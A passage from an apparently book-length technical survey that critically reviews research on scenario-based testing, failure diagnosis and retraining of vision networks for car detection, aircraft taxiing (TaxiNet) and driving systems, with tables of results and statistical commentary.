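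√((6.1² + 3.2²) / 8) ≈ 2.4

The gain is then 2.5 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 11 points. The 1.6-point rise in recall could easily be chance. The best evidence is in the appendix, where Fremont and colleagues repeat the comparison with average precision, a measure that combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. Average precision rose from 61.7 ± 2.2 to 65.8 ± 1.2, a gain of more than four standard errors.

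Any Scenic images might have produced the gain, since they differ from the screenshots in more than overlap, for instance in how many cars they show. A second version of the experiment addresses this by using Scenic to generate all the training images. After training on 1,000 images of two cars placed at random, SqueezeDet found 82.1% of the cars in the overlap test. It found 89.7% when a fifth of those training images were replaced with images of overlapping cars, and 90.1% when three tenths were replaced. The scores on ordinary two-car images did not fall. The improvement was mainly in recall, whereas in the first version it was in precision, so the images of overlapping cars corrected different kinds of error in the two networks.

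In each version, one program generated both the training and the test images of overlapping cars, and every test image came from the game. The experiments therefore don't show that the detector got better at detecting overlapping cars on real roads.

### One car seen as three

The third experiment started from an image in the first experiment for which the network mistakenly drew three boxes for one car, seen from behind at a slight angle. Fremont and colleagues wrote programs that kept most of the scene fixed and varied the rest, then generated 150 images from each program. If precision is higher when a feature varies, the feature's original value probably contributed to the mistake.

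| What varies | Precision |
|---|---|
| model and color | 80.3% |
| background | 50.5% |
| small random changes to position, heading and color (`mutate`) | 62.8% |
| position, but always close to the camera | 53.1% |
| position, with the same apparent angle | 58.9% |
| position and angle | 67.5% |
| background, model and color | 61.3% |
| position, but close and with the same apparent angle | 52.4% |
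| position and model, but close | 58.6% |

Recall was at least 98.6% in every row, so the problem was always that the network drew extra boxes. It still drew about two boxes per car when only the background varied. Changing the car's model and color but keeping it in the original spot brought precision almost back to its general level. Letting the viewing angle vary raised precision from 58.9% to 67.5%, and keeping the car close lowered it from 58.9% to 52.4%. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the car's model, its closeness and the viewing angle all contributed, and that the model mattered little once the car was close.

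Some of these comparisons are weak evidence. A one-car image usually scores 100%, 50% or 33%, depending on the number of boxes, so with 150 images per program, a difference of 5 or 6 points is close to what chance alone can produce. The researchers also ranked the background as the least important feature, which is hard to reconcile with the first and seventh rows. New models and colors gave 80.3% in the original place but only 61.3% when the place changed as well. The original place must have been easier than average for most cars. Varying one feature at a time would not reveal this interaction.

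The researchers then wrote a broader program for a single car of any model close to the camera, and a narrower one that also required a shallow viewing angle. They replaced 400 of the 4,000 training images with images from one of the two programs. As a baseline, they used classical augmentation, which makes new training images by altering an old one, in this case by cropping, mirroring and blurring the misclassified image.

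| Replacement for 10% of the training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| none | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| altered copies of the misclassified image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| close car | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| close car at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

The altered copies made the network worse, presumably because it overfit to 400 versions of one picture. This is only weak evidence against augmentation in general, which engineers normally apply to a whole training set. The close-car images raised precision on the general test by 4.5 points and lowered recall by about one point. Fremont and colleagues don't report how much these results varied between runs. Precision varied by several points between runs in the overlap experiment, so the 1.1-point gain from the shallow-angle program could easily be due to chance.

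### Extracting rules for failures

Finding the cause this way took three rounds of programs written by hand. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, automated the search for causes. They trained SqueezeDet on 10,000 images from the game and wrote four Scenic programs for awkward traffic situations. The procedure for each program had four steps:

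1. Generate 950 images and record the semantic features of each, such as the hour, the weather and the models, colors and positions of the cars.
2. Label each image correct or incorrect. An image is correct if its F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is above 0.8.
3. Extract rules that predict the label from the features.
4. Add the best rule to the program, which then generates mostly successes or mostly failures.

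The threshold in step 2 is stricter for images with fewer cars. With one car in the image, a single extra box lowers the score to 0.67, so the image fails. With four cars, the network can miss one and still pass with 0.86, even if the missed car is about to cause a crash.

For step 3, Kim and colleagues compared two methods. A decision tree repeatedly splits the whole set of images, for example at a distance of 11 meters, until each group is mostly correct or mostly incorrect. The anchor method starts from one image and looks for a few conditions that keep the label the same when everything else varies. This requires many variations of each image, and rendering them all would take too long, so Kim and colleagues used a simpler model trained on the recorded features in place of the game and the detector.

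| Situation | Correct images: original program → with success rule | Incorrect images: original program → with failure rule |
|---|---|---|
| car sticking out over a traffic island | 65.3% → 89.4% | 34.7% → 87.2% |
| one car hiding another at a T-junction | 72.3% → 82.3% | 27.7% → 44.9% |
| three cars merging, with the sun ahead | 61.7% → 79.4% | 38.3% → 83.4% |
| sudden lane change with an oncoming car | 89.6% → 96.2% | 10.4% → 57.3% |

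In the first situation, the success rule amounts to "the other car is more than 11 meters away". The failure rule requires the car to be at most 8.84 meters away, to satisfy a limit on its x-coordinate, and to be one particular model. These rules agree with the earlier finding that close cars confused SqueezeDet, even though nearby cars ought to be easier to detect than distant ones.

These are the best results from four variants of the method, two of which also used the pattern of active neurons inside the network. That extra information often helped with successes but usually not with failures. In the lane-change situation, one variant produced a "failure" rule under which the network failed slightly less often than before.

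A rule can also predict failures without explaining them. The best failure rule for the lane change specifies three car models and three narrow color ranges. If models and colors are uniform and independent, only about one scene in 180,000 fits the rule, so it describes little more than the image from which the anchor method built it. Kim and colleagues report that the rule covers 87% of the original feature space. That can't be right if "covers" has its ordinary meaning, because fixing one car's model out of 14 leaves at most about 7% of the space.

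The weak result at the T-junction probably has a different cause. The game automatically put pedestrians near the camera, and SqueezeDet often mistook them for cars. No Scenic feature recorded these pedestrians, so no rule could be based on them.

### Tests of newer models

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used Scenic and the CARLA simulator to test vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It tested two small models, Llava-1.5-7B (2023) and Qwen2-VL-7B (2024), on about 200 sampled scenes for each combination of question and weather. The correct answer to "Is a right turn possible?" was always yes. Qwen2-VL answered correctly about 83% of the time in clear weather and 6% of the time in hard rain (95% confidence interval 3% to 10%).

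In one of the rainy scenes, Qwen2-VL advised against the turn because of poor visibility. The road was clear, so the answer counts as wrong, but it looks more like excessive caution than a perception failure. When asked whether the vehicle needed to stop, both models did better in rain than in clear weather. A shift toward caution could explain this too, if enough of the scenes contained a barrier. Llava's worst error is less defensible, because it described the road as clear when a barrier was in plain view.

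Scenario programs have also exposed failures in a complete driving system, the open-source Autoware. In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026), tests revealed errors that human reviewers had not expected, some in Autoware's control software. *Safe2Drive* (2026) tests two learned driving models on 100 simulated routes. Both performed poorly where roadworks changed the lanes. On stormy nights, SimLingo, which uses only cameras, collided far more often than LEAD, which also uses radar and laser sensors.

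A simulator limits such tests to the features that it can vary and render. In *SeFaR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) therefore replace scenario programs with an image-editing model that changes one feature of an existing picture. They tested a network that computes steering and acceleration from images, and required it not to accelerate when a vehicle was less than 10 meters ahead in its lane. The network broke this rule in 39.7% of tests where the vehicle ahead was recolored green, 11.3% where it was blue, and 10.5% where it was a truck.

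An edit can accidentally change more than the color. In automatic checks, about 91% of the edited driving images still met the conditions of the rule under test, so the images behind the two lower failure rates should be inspected. The network was trained on CARLA images, so a Scenic program that varies only the color of the car ahead could confirm the problem with green in CARLA.

Failures found in simulation may come from the artificial images. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) uses a Scenic program to search real driving recordings for the same situation. A recording matches if the program could have produced its starting scene and everything the vehicles then did. Suppose the program makes a car change lanes at a random distance of 1 to 15 meters from an obstacle. A real car 10 meters from the obstacle matches whether it is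 staying in its lane or changing lanes. An engineer can run the detector on the matching recordings to see whether it fails there too.

The search was more accurate and orders of magnitude faster than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, two general-purpose models that looked for the situations directly in the videos. The accuracy test covered only four situations with five videos each, and it relied on recordings in which people had already labeled the positions of cars and pedestrians, which is the work that simulation was meant to avoid.

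## Retraining a network on its own mistakes

Before Fremont and colleagues could write a program for better training images, they had to work out why SqueezeDet drew three boxes around one car. A more automatic method skips this diagnosis: a computer collects images that the network gets wrong and adds them to the training set. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, tested it on the same detector. The procedure is a loop:

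1. A sampler picks a "modification", a list of values that describes one image.
2. An image generator renders the image and records the true box around each car.
3. The network draws its own boxes.
4. If precision or recall is below 0.75, the program saves the image and enters its values in an error table. Otherwise it discards the image.
5. Once the program has saved enough images, the engineers retrain the network on the original training set plus the saved images.
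6. The loop starts again with the new network.

Each image shows one to three cars. Missing even one counts as a mistake, because recall is then at most 2/3. One extra box in an image of three cars gives a precision of exactly 0.75, which passes.

The generator pastes pictures of cars onto pictures of roads, using 35 backgrounds and 36 car models. A modification has 14 values: the background, three car models, a sideways position and a distance for each car, and the brightness, sharpness, contrast and color of the whole picture. For each background, a person marks the part of the road where cars may stand and sets the size of cars at its near and far edges. The generator calculates the sizes in between.

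### Measuring variety

A training set of near-identical mistakes would teach the network little, so Dreossi and colleagues defined a distance between two modifications a and b:

d(a, b) = (number of differences in background and car models) + √(sum of squared differences in the other ten values)

In the paper's example, two images show the same cars on the same road but differ in two position values, which are 0.50 and 0.41 in the first image and 0.20 and 0.80 in the second. The distance between them is √(0.30² + 0.39²) ≈ 0.49. The published figure is 0.48, presumably because the printed positions are rounded. A third image has the same positions as the first but a different background and one different car, so it is 2 away from the first and about 2.49 from the second.

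One version of the sampler requires all saved images to be at least 0.5 apart, which would exclude one of the first two images. Changing the background or a single car model adds 1 to the distance, so the rule only affects images with the same background and car models. For two cars there are 35 × 36 × 36 = 45,360 combinations, so random images seldom share one. In 10,000 tries, random sampling found 103 mistakes without the rule and 96 with it.

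### Reading an error table

The columns of an error table can hold explicit or implicit features. The sampler sets explicit features, such as brightness. Implicit features are descriptions that a person supplies, such as a car's color or whether the road runs through a forest. The sampler can't set "white car" directly, so someone has to look up which car models are white.

Features can be ordered, like brightness, or unordered, like the background. For unordered features, Dreossi and colleagues count which combinations occur most often. Among 500 mistakes, 13 showed a forest road with one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. They concluded that the network does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads. But those 13 images are only 2.6% of the mistakes, and as with the orange cars in the traffic cone example, the count is hard to interpret without knowing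 how many such images the network got right.

For ordered features, Dreossi and colleagues compute the first principal component, the direction in which the mistakes are most spread out. Each feature gets a value for how much it contributes to that direction. In the same set of mistakes, the first car's sideways position had a value of 0.74, brightness 0.45 and contrast 0.44. The researchers concluded that the network was not robust to changes in these features.

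A simple case suggests that a large value means the feature does not matter. Suppose a network fails whenever the picture is very bright, wherever the car is. All the mistakes then have nearly the same brightness, while the car's positions cover the whole road. Position gets a value near 1 and brightness a value near 0, although brightness causes every failure. Dreossi and colleagues interpret the values this way when they introduce the method, but the opposite way when they discuss their results.

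Even the correct reading depends on the sampling ranges. If failures are unrelated to position or brightness, but the sampler draws position from a range twice as wide as the one for brightness, position still has four times the variance and dominates the component. It would be safer to compare each feature's distribution among the mistakes with its distribution among all the tests.

### What retraining achieved

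The original SqueezeDet, trained on 1,500 generated images, had a precision and recall of about 98% on ordinary test images. Dreossi and colleagues then used four samplers to collect 1,500 mistakes each. They added half of each collection to the training set and kept the other half for testing. A fifth test set mixed mistakes from all four samplers. For comparison, they also applied classical augmentation to half of the original training images. Averaged over the five test sets, the results were:

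| Addition to the training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| none | 60.0% | 71.7% |
| classical augmentation | 64.9% | 76.2% |
| mistakes found by random sampling | 74.5% | 86.3% |
| mistakes found by random sampling, at least 0.5 apart | 75.0% | 86.0% |
| mistakes found by Halton sampling | 76.1% | 85.0% |
| mistakes found by cross-entropy | 76.1% | 77.9% |

The first row is low because the test images are ones the original network got wrong. Almost any retrained network would do somewhat better on them, since it would make different mistakes. The comparison with classical augmentation is fairer, and it still shows an advantage of about 10 points in precision and, except for cross-entropy, 9 to 10 points in recall.

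Cross-entropy concentrates its search on a few regions, so its images probably resembled each other. When tested on the mistakes cross-entropy found, the network trained on randomly found mistakes had higher recall (72.4%) than the network trained on cross-entropy's (70.1%). Dreossi and colleagues rank Halton sampling best overall and credit the variety of its images. They report that it raised recall by 14.6 points, but their detailed results give 13.3, which puts Halton about level with the two random methods.

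The experiment lacks one important control, a network trained on 750 new images chosen without regard to whether the original network got them right. Unlike the altered copies, the mistakes were images the network had failed on, and they also showed new scenes. Selecting for failure probably helped, since the network already handled nearly all ordinary images, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of adding new scenes.

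Dreossi and colleagues also used the error table to guide the search, restricting the sampler to the combinations that occurred most often among the mistakes, such as a white Porsche or a narrow bridge in a forest. The sampler then found 329 mistakes in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 for random sampling and 287 for Halton. Retraining on 250 images found this way worked about as well as retraining on 750 from the other samplers. They present this as a benefit of the table, but in another of their experiments, 255 random mistakes also worked as well as 750. The table made mistakes easier to find, but there is no good evidence that it made each one more useful for training.

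VerifAI supports retraining a network on its own mistakes. According to its tutorial, an engineer can retrain on random entries from the error table, on the entries most similar to each other, or on new images generated from the principal components. The cross-entropy results are a reason to be careful with the most similar entries.

### Several rounds

Dreossi and colleagues repeated the loop with random sampling to see whether they would eventually find no more mistakes. In each round they trained four networks with different numbers of mistakes added to the training data, then continued with the best one. The table gives precision and recall for the networks they continued with and for the third-round network with the best scores.

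| Network | Ordinary images | Mistakes from round 1 | Mistakes from round 2 | Mistakes from round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 98.5 / 98.4 | 69.6 / 79.8 | | |
| after round 1 | 98.8 / 99.1 | 82.0 / 92.2 | 59.2 / 84.1 | |
| after round 2 | 99.0 / 99.4 | 86.5 / 93.4 | 82.2 / 91.9 | 53.1 / 70.2 |
| after round 3 | 99.7 / 99.7 | 83.8 / 91.2 | 81.0 / 90.4 | 87.9 / 94.7 |

The network's performance on ordinary images rose slightly each time it was retrained with added mistakes. Scores on older mistakes fell a little in the last round, but this may be chance. The four networks from that round had precisions between 71% and 84% on the first set of mistakes, and precision had no clear relation to the number of images added.

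Finding new mistakes took longer each round, about 6 hours in the first, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth search after more than 50 hours. They treat this growing effort as an informal measure of assurance, which is reasonable if limited to the roads and cars in the generator. They used only generated images for training and testing, and left real photographs to future work.

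### When the method overfits

Retraining on mistakes should work best when a network fails because it has seen too few similar examples. It can't help when the image lacks the necessary information, and it may do little for other reasons. For example, adding failure data did not help one aircraft taxiing network. Retraining can also teach the network a shortcut that removes the known failures but causes new ones.

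Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) use such a shortcut in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. They retrain driving networks that turn camera images and navigation instructions into a planned path. Their main scenario, inserted into a 3D reconstruction of a real street, has a pedestrian step out from behind another vehicle. They divide the scenarios into four groups by how much time the car has to react and measure the failure rate in each. They then split the next round's training scenarios in proportion to these rates. If the failure rates are 60%, 30%, 20% and 10%, 400 new scenarios would be split into about 200, 100, 67 and 33.

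Each scenario also has a twin without the pedestrian. When Luo and colleagues left the twins out of the training data, one network's collision-free rate rose from 75.1% to 94.4%. But its progress score in the twin scenes fell from 0.67 to 0.22, because it had learned to brake whether or not a pedestrian appeared. This network would have ranked as the better one on a test set with only failure scenes.

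Their study also includes the control missing from the 2018 experiment. With the same amount of training, the network reached 75.1% when failure rates determined the new data, and about 69% when the data was spread evenly or at random. It reached 72.3% when failure rates were measured only once, after the first round. With 200 test scenarios, the difference between 72.3% and 75.1% is small enough that updating the rates may not have mattered.

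*CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that targeting failures and generating new videos work best together. Its system uses a vision-language model to describe why a planned path led to a collision, then generates videos of similar situations. The average collision rate was 0.35% after retraining on randomly duplicated data, 0.31% with generated videos but no targeting, 0.29% with targeting but not the new video generator, and 0.19% with both.

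Targeting can also make a result look better than it is. In *DriveDreamer-RSI*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) find the 75 scenes on which a detector does worst and have an AI agent edit other scenes to resemble them, adding objects or changing the weather. This raised average precision across object types by 4.1 points over their baseline, with about half as many synthetic frames. The 75 scenes came from the same 150 used to measure the gain. The detector never trained on the test scenes themselves, but it trained on scenes edited to resemble half of them, so the gain on new scenes may be smaller. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring results on a separate test set that they use for nothing else.

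Training time is another possible confounder. In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier studies often trained for twice as long with synthetic data as without it. When they trained on real data alone for twice as long, average precision reached 38.4%, while five earlier methods that used synthetic data reached 35.4% to 38.1%. Their own method, which adds just 420 edited samples, reached 38.7%. Dreossi and colleagues trained every network for 65 passes through its data, so adding 750 images to the original 1,500 also meant 50% more training steps. The extra steps may account for some of the improvement over the original network.

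Synthetic images can introduce new errors. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) reports that raising the synthetic share of a training set above 25% to 50% generally made a detector worse, because the detector learned artifacts that real images don't have. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using synthetic images only to find scenes the detector handles poorly, such as cities, and then adding real images of those scenes. This raised average precision by up to 13 points, though they measured the gain on synthetic images.

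### Mistakes in driving

The generator already provides the correct answer when a detector fails, but someone has to supply a better path when a driving network fails. Luo and colleagues use a driver programmed with fixed rules for this, and *RefineDrive* (2026) describes a method that corrects the paths on which the network itself caused a collision or left the road.

Correcting single decisions may not be enough. Luo and colleagues first trained a network called AutoVLA on recorded situations, where its plans did not affect what it saw next. The share of collision-free plans rose from 26% to 58%. But in closed-loop tests, its rate of collisions with pedestrians rose from 36% to 75%. Further training in closed loop reduced the rate to 12%.

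They also tested another of the networks, ReCogDrive, in a full-size car on a closed track with a pedestrian dummy. The original network passed safely in one of five trials and the retrained one in four of five. If retraining had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about one time in five. The version with additional closed-loop training, which had done best in simulation, passed safely in two of five.

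## An aircraft that steers itself along the runway

The taxiing network that did not improve with added failure images is part of TaxiNet, an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centerline of a runway. Boeing built TaxiNet for a program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The network estimates two numbers from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing. The cross-track error is the plane's distance to the left or right of the centerline, and the heading error is the angle between the plane's direction and the centerline. A handwritten controller converts both into a steering angle.

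In 2020, Fremont and colleagues worked with Boeing to test, diagnose and retrain TaxiNet, using Scenic, VerifAI and the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing did not at first tell the Berkeley team which images it had used for training, so the team could not know where the gaps in the data were. After the first round of experiments, Boeing shared the training details, and the team trained its own version of TaxiNet and repeated the experiments. The results were similar, and the figures below come from the second round.

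### The 1.5-meter rule

Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline at all times. To cover more situations, Fremont and colleagues let the plane start up to 8 meters away and weakened the rule. The plane now had to come within 1.5 meters of the centerline in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds.

A plane that obeys the limit from second 6 onward also obeys it from second 10 onward. The weaker rule is therefore a requirement on the last 20 seconds, and its robustness value is

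ρ = 1.5 − (largest distance from the centerline between seconds 10 and 30)

A plane that drifts 4 meters off the line in second 25 scores −2.5.

The semantic feature space had six dimensions: the plane's sideways offset, its distance along the runway, its heading, the time of day (6 am to 6 pm), the type of cloud and the amount of rain. In Scenic 3 syntax, the lines for weather and position look like this:

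```
weather = Discrete({
    (Uniform(0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5), 0): 2,
    (Uniform(3, 4, 5), Range(0.25, 1)): 1})
param cloud_type = weather[0]
param rain_percent = weather[1]
ego = new Plane at (Range(-8, 8), Range(0, 2000)),
    facing Range(-30, 30) deg
```

Rain requires clouds, so the program samples rain and cloud type together. Two thirds of runs are dry and can have any of six cloud types, including a clear sky, which appears in one run out of nine. The rest combine rain with one of the three cloud types that allow it.

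### Three causes of failure

Fremont and colleagues ran more than 4,000 random simulations. TaxiNet satisfied the weaker rule in only 55.2% of them, and the plane left the runway in 9.1%. Failures this common were easy to find, so the team focused on explaining them. They plotted the robustness values of all runs, including the successful ones, against each feature.

TaxiNet did well in the late morning and consistently failed in the early morning. Fremont and colleagues attribute this to dim light. They did not test that explanation separately, but at 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, which supports it.

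The plot of robustness against starting distance was flat except between 1,350 and 1,500 meters down the runway. Planes that started there had robustness values around −30, which means they strayed more than 31 meters from the centerline. On the airport map, another runway crosses at about 1,450 meters, and in the simulated images the crossing obscures both the centerline and the edge markings.

The third cause was harder to find. At 2 pm, TaxiNet did better under stratus clouds than under a clear sky, the reverse of the morning pattern. Too much light could not be the reason, because TaxiNet did very well at noon. The team compared images from different hours and noticed that the plane's own shadow appears in the images shortly after noon and moves across them during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter.

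To check this, they wrote a program that kept the sky clear and the starting position fixed and varied only the time, using Halton sampling to choose the times. They ran it once as usual and once with X-Plane's shadows switched off. Performance fluctuated strongly throughout the afternoon in the usual runs, but the fluctuations disappeared without shadows. Of the three explanations, this one has the best support, because the two sets of runs differed only in the shadows.

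### Replacing the network with the truth

A plane can miss the centerline because the network estimates its position incorrectly or because the controller steers badly. To separate these causes, Fremont and colleagues fed the controller the true offset and heading from the simulator and reran the counterexamples. Every run satisfied the rule, so they attributed all the failures to the network.

This kind of fault localization works for any component whose correct output the simulator can supply. It is harder to apply to a controller, since many different steering angles can bring a plane back to the line.

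The test shows that the controller works with perfect estimates, but a different controller might have coped with the imperfect ones. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) studied this for a similar taxiing system in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They assumed that the network makes the worst possible error within fixed bounds at every moment. With bounds that covered nearly all of the network's errors, the original controller was unsafe, but retuned versions were safe. Even when the network is at fault, then, retuning the controller could be an easier repair than improving the network.

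### Three retrained versions

Fremont and colleagues then trained new versions of the network with the same settings and number of images as before. Each image came from a different sampled scene.

| Version | Source of the training scenes | Satisfied the rule | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | Boeing's training set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| generic | the test program, sampled at random | 82% | 3.9% |
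| Halton | the test program, with Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| specialized | more scenes near the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from training on the full range of times of day and weather, which removed the failures linked to either. The new versions had some advantage in the tests because the same program generated their training images and the test runs.

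If each version faced about 4,000 runs, the difference between 82% and 83% could be due to chance. The drop from 3.9% to 0.6% is far too large to be explained that way. However, each row describes a single trained network, and retraining could give a different result.

Neither the generic nor the Halton version could handle the crossing. For the specialized version, the team placed half of the training scenes, up from a fifth, 1,200 to 1,600 meters down the runway. Another 35% went in the first 400 meters, where the network also had trouble, and the other 1,200 meters got 15%, down from 60%. Near the crossing, the plane rarely left the runway but still typically strayed several meters from the line. On the rest of the runway, the specialized version did worse than the other two.

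Even the best version broke the rule in 14% of runs. Fremont and colleagues say this is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and they describe TaxiNet as a simple prototype that nobody intends to deploy.

### Learning a program of failures

To write the specialized program, someone first had to notice the crossing. Fremont and colleagues also produced such a program automatically. They started from the general test program and let VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler shift its distributions toward failures of the generic version. After about 1,200 runs, the distribution of starting distances had changed as follows:

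| Distance along the runway | Original probability | Learned probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 m | 10% | 5% |
| 1,200–1,400 m | 10% | 16% |
| 1,400–1,600 m | 10% | 79% |
| everywhere else | 70% | about 1% |

The sampler found the crossing without a map. The result is also a scenario program, but it mostly describes one failure and now includes almost none of the rarer ones.

The obvious next step was to train on scenes from the learned program. Fremont and colleagues trained the generic version for another 20 passes through its data, after enlarging the data by 20% with one of three kinds of image:

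| Images added | Satisfied the rule |
|---|---|
| none, no further training | 82% |
| ordinary scenes from the test program | 85% |
| scenes from the learned failure program | 82% |
| scenes 1,350 to 1,550 meters down the runway | 73% |

Training on images of failures was less useful than training on ordinary images, and training on images of the crossing made the network worse. In the car detector experiments, adding images the detector got wrong to the training data had helped, but most of the test sets in those experiments also consisted of such images. The taxiing tests covered the whole range of conditions, so worse performance elsewhere on the runway fully affected the results.

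Too many images of the crossing can't be the whole explanation. The strip around the crossing, from 1,350 to 1,550 meters, is a tenth of the runway, and the added images raised its share of the training set from about 10% to 25%. But the specialized version had the same excess and did best of all. Two differences may matter more. The specialized version was trained from scratch, whereas the others started from an already trained network. It also kept an ordinary validation set, the images that engineers use to monitor a network during training. In the other experiments, the team added the extra images to the validation set too, which could have favored a network that gained accuracy at the crossing but lost it elsewhere.

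The crossing images may also be poor training data. If an image shows no markings, the network can't work out the offset from it, and the guess with the smallest average error is the middle of the range, "on the centerline". A network that learns to guess this for unclear images will steer too little whenever the markings are faint. Fremont and colleagues didn't test any of these explanations, and they report only one network for each kind of image.

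### Handing control to a backup

If retraining can't remove a failure, the system can at least stop relying on the network when that failure is likely. To learn when that is, Torfah, Junges and colleagues ran 500 simulations with the same Scenic program in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (2021). They marked the moments at which the plane would soon stray more than 2.5 meters from the line, then trained a decision tree to predict these moments from the weather, the time of day and the starting position. The tree raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, which matches the shadow problem.

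In many runs, the plane still left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet (about 305 meters) from the start of the runway, where long black skid marks covered the centerline. Fremont and colleagues had included a tire mark as a feature but dropped it because it made almost no difference. Longer stretches of skid marks evidently mattered, and they may also explain why the retrained networks struggled in the first 400 meters. Once Torfah and colleagues gave the tree information about skid marks, it learned to switch to a backup controller after ten time steps on them. They show this in example runs but give no overall failure rate. The backup controller was a simple imitation of a human driver.

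Backups can also guard against deliberate interference. In simulations with another taxiing network, *GUARDIAN* (2026) kept the plane on the runway while an attacker made small changes to the camera images. The calculation took about 0.03 seconds per step.

### Every unsafe starting position

Random runs reveal common failures first. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, instead mapped all the starting positions from which a plane would leave the runway, using a different network for the same task. Their method has three steps:

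1. Divide offset, distance and heading into 101 values each, which gives about a million positions.
2. Render one image at each position and record the steering command that results.
3. Work backward from the runway's edge. A position is unsafe if it is off the runway or if its steering command leads to an unsafe position a moment later.

For each starting position, the method computes the aircraft's smallest margin to the runway's edge over the whole run. This is the robustness value of the rule "always stay on the runway". The computation took about 6.5 hours. Simulating a run from every position would have taken an estimated 67 days, because a full run needs a new image at each step.

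The map showed a cluster of failures at 110 meters, where the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centerline. The plane taxied correctly when Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a runway-colored patch, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to see. Random simulation needed 145 runs on average to produce this failure. In a test of 4,000 runs, the failure would appear about 28 times, few enough to go unnoticed among hundreds of other failures.

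Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, extended the map to different hours, cloud conditions and airports. The plane's shadow was visible in the evening but barely affected the network they tested. The shadow problem therefore came from Boeing's network and its training images, and a wing-mounted camera does not make it unavoidable. Chakraborty et al. also found positions where the network's estimate was far off but the plane recovered, and others where a small error grew until the plane left the runway.

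They used the map to train a second network to detect dangerous images, and slowed the plane whenever this detector flagged an image. The share of unsafe starting positions fell from 25.75% to 14.83%. At San Francisco's airport, which was not in the training data, the detector caught 99.9% of the dangerous images but classified only 70% to 72% of all images correctly, so a real plane there would often slow down unnecessarily. Unlike Fremont and colleagues, they also report that retraining on a carefully chosen set of failures made their taxiing network more robust.

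### Proofs about a stand-in camera

A proof that the plane will stay on the runway has to cover every image the camera might produce, and no formula describes those images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaces the camera with a neural network that generates runway images from the plane's offset and heading, plus two numbers for other variation. This generator and the perception network together form a single network with only four inputs, and a verification tool can bound its possible outputs.

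This required much simpler images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes how color images of 200 by 360 pixels were reduced to gray ones of 8 by 16, which cut each image from 216,000 numbers to 128. The proof also covers only what the generator can draw, so it doesn't apply to crossing runways if the generator never draws them.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) present a more recent generator in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. Its pixel error is about a fifth lower than that of an earlier generator of the same size. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces.

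In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) avoided generating images. They ran Boeing's network on 11,108 images and counted its errors. For example, when the plane pointed straight ahead, the network recognized this in 67.5% of images. They then used software for analyzing random processes to calculate how likely such errors are to take the plane off the taxiway. The network's average offset error was 1.185 meters, which would use up most of a 1.5-meter tolerance.

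Their model draws a new error at every step, independent of the last, so the probability of five wrong headings in a row is 0.325⁵, or about 0.4%. But a shadow or a missing centerline stays in view for many images and can cause the same error each time, so the true probability may be much higher.

### Taxiing and landing since 2025

Boeing has since tested automatic taxiing on a real Cessna Caravan, the type of aircraft that Chakraborty and Bansal simulated. In early 2025, the plane taxied at a NASA facility in California while its pilots kept their hands mostly off the controls. Boeing (2025) describes a system that combines digital taxi instructions with sensor data, but does not mention TaxiNet or explain how the system perceives the runway.

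Other researchers use cameras to guide landings. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and Carneiro, 2025) presents a network that estimates its own uncertainty along with the aircraft's position, and a check that rejects faulty estimates during operation. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) is an Airbus-supported project to detect the runway's lines in the image.

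According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), a collection of landing images, studies have shown that landing by camera alone is technically feasible, but they typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator. Fremont and colleagues also tested and retrained TaxiNet only in X-Plane, so their results don't show how well it would handle real shadows and worn paint.

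## From simulation to a test track: the Apollo driving system

A failure in a simulator does not prove that the real machine would fail. In 2020, Fremont and colleagues checked whether simulated results held in reality by repeating simulated tests with a full-size car. They worked with LG, the maker of the LGSVL simulator, and with the motorists' association AAA at GoMentum Station, a test track in Concord, California. The simulator contained a detailed copy of the track. The car was a Lincoln MKZ with a camera, satellite positioning and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. It ran Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu that handles everything from perception to steering.

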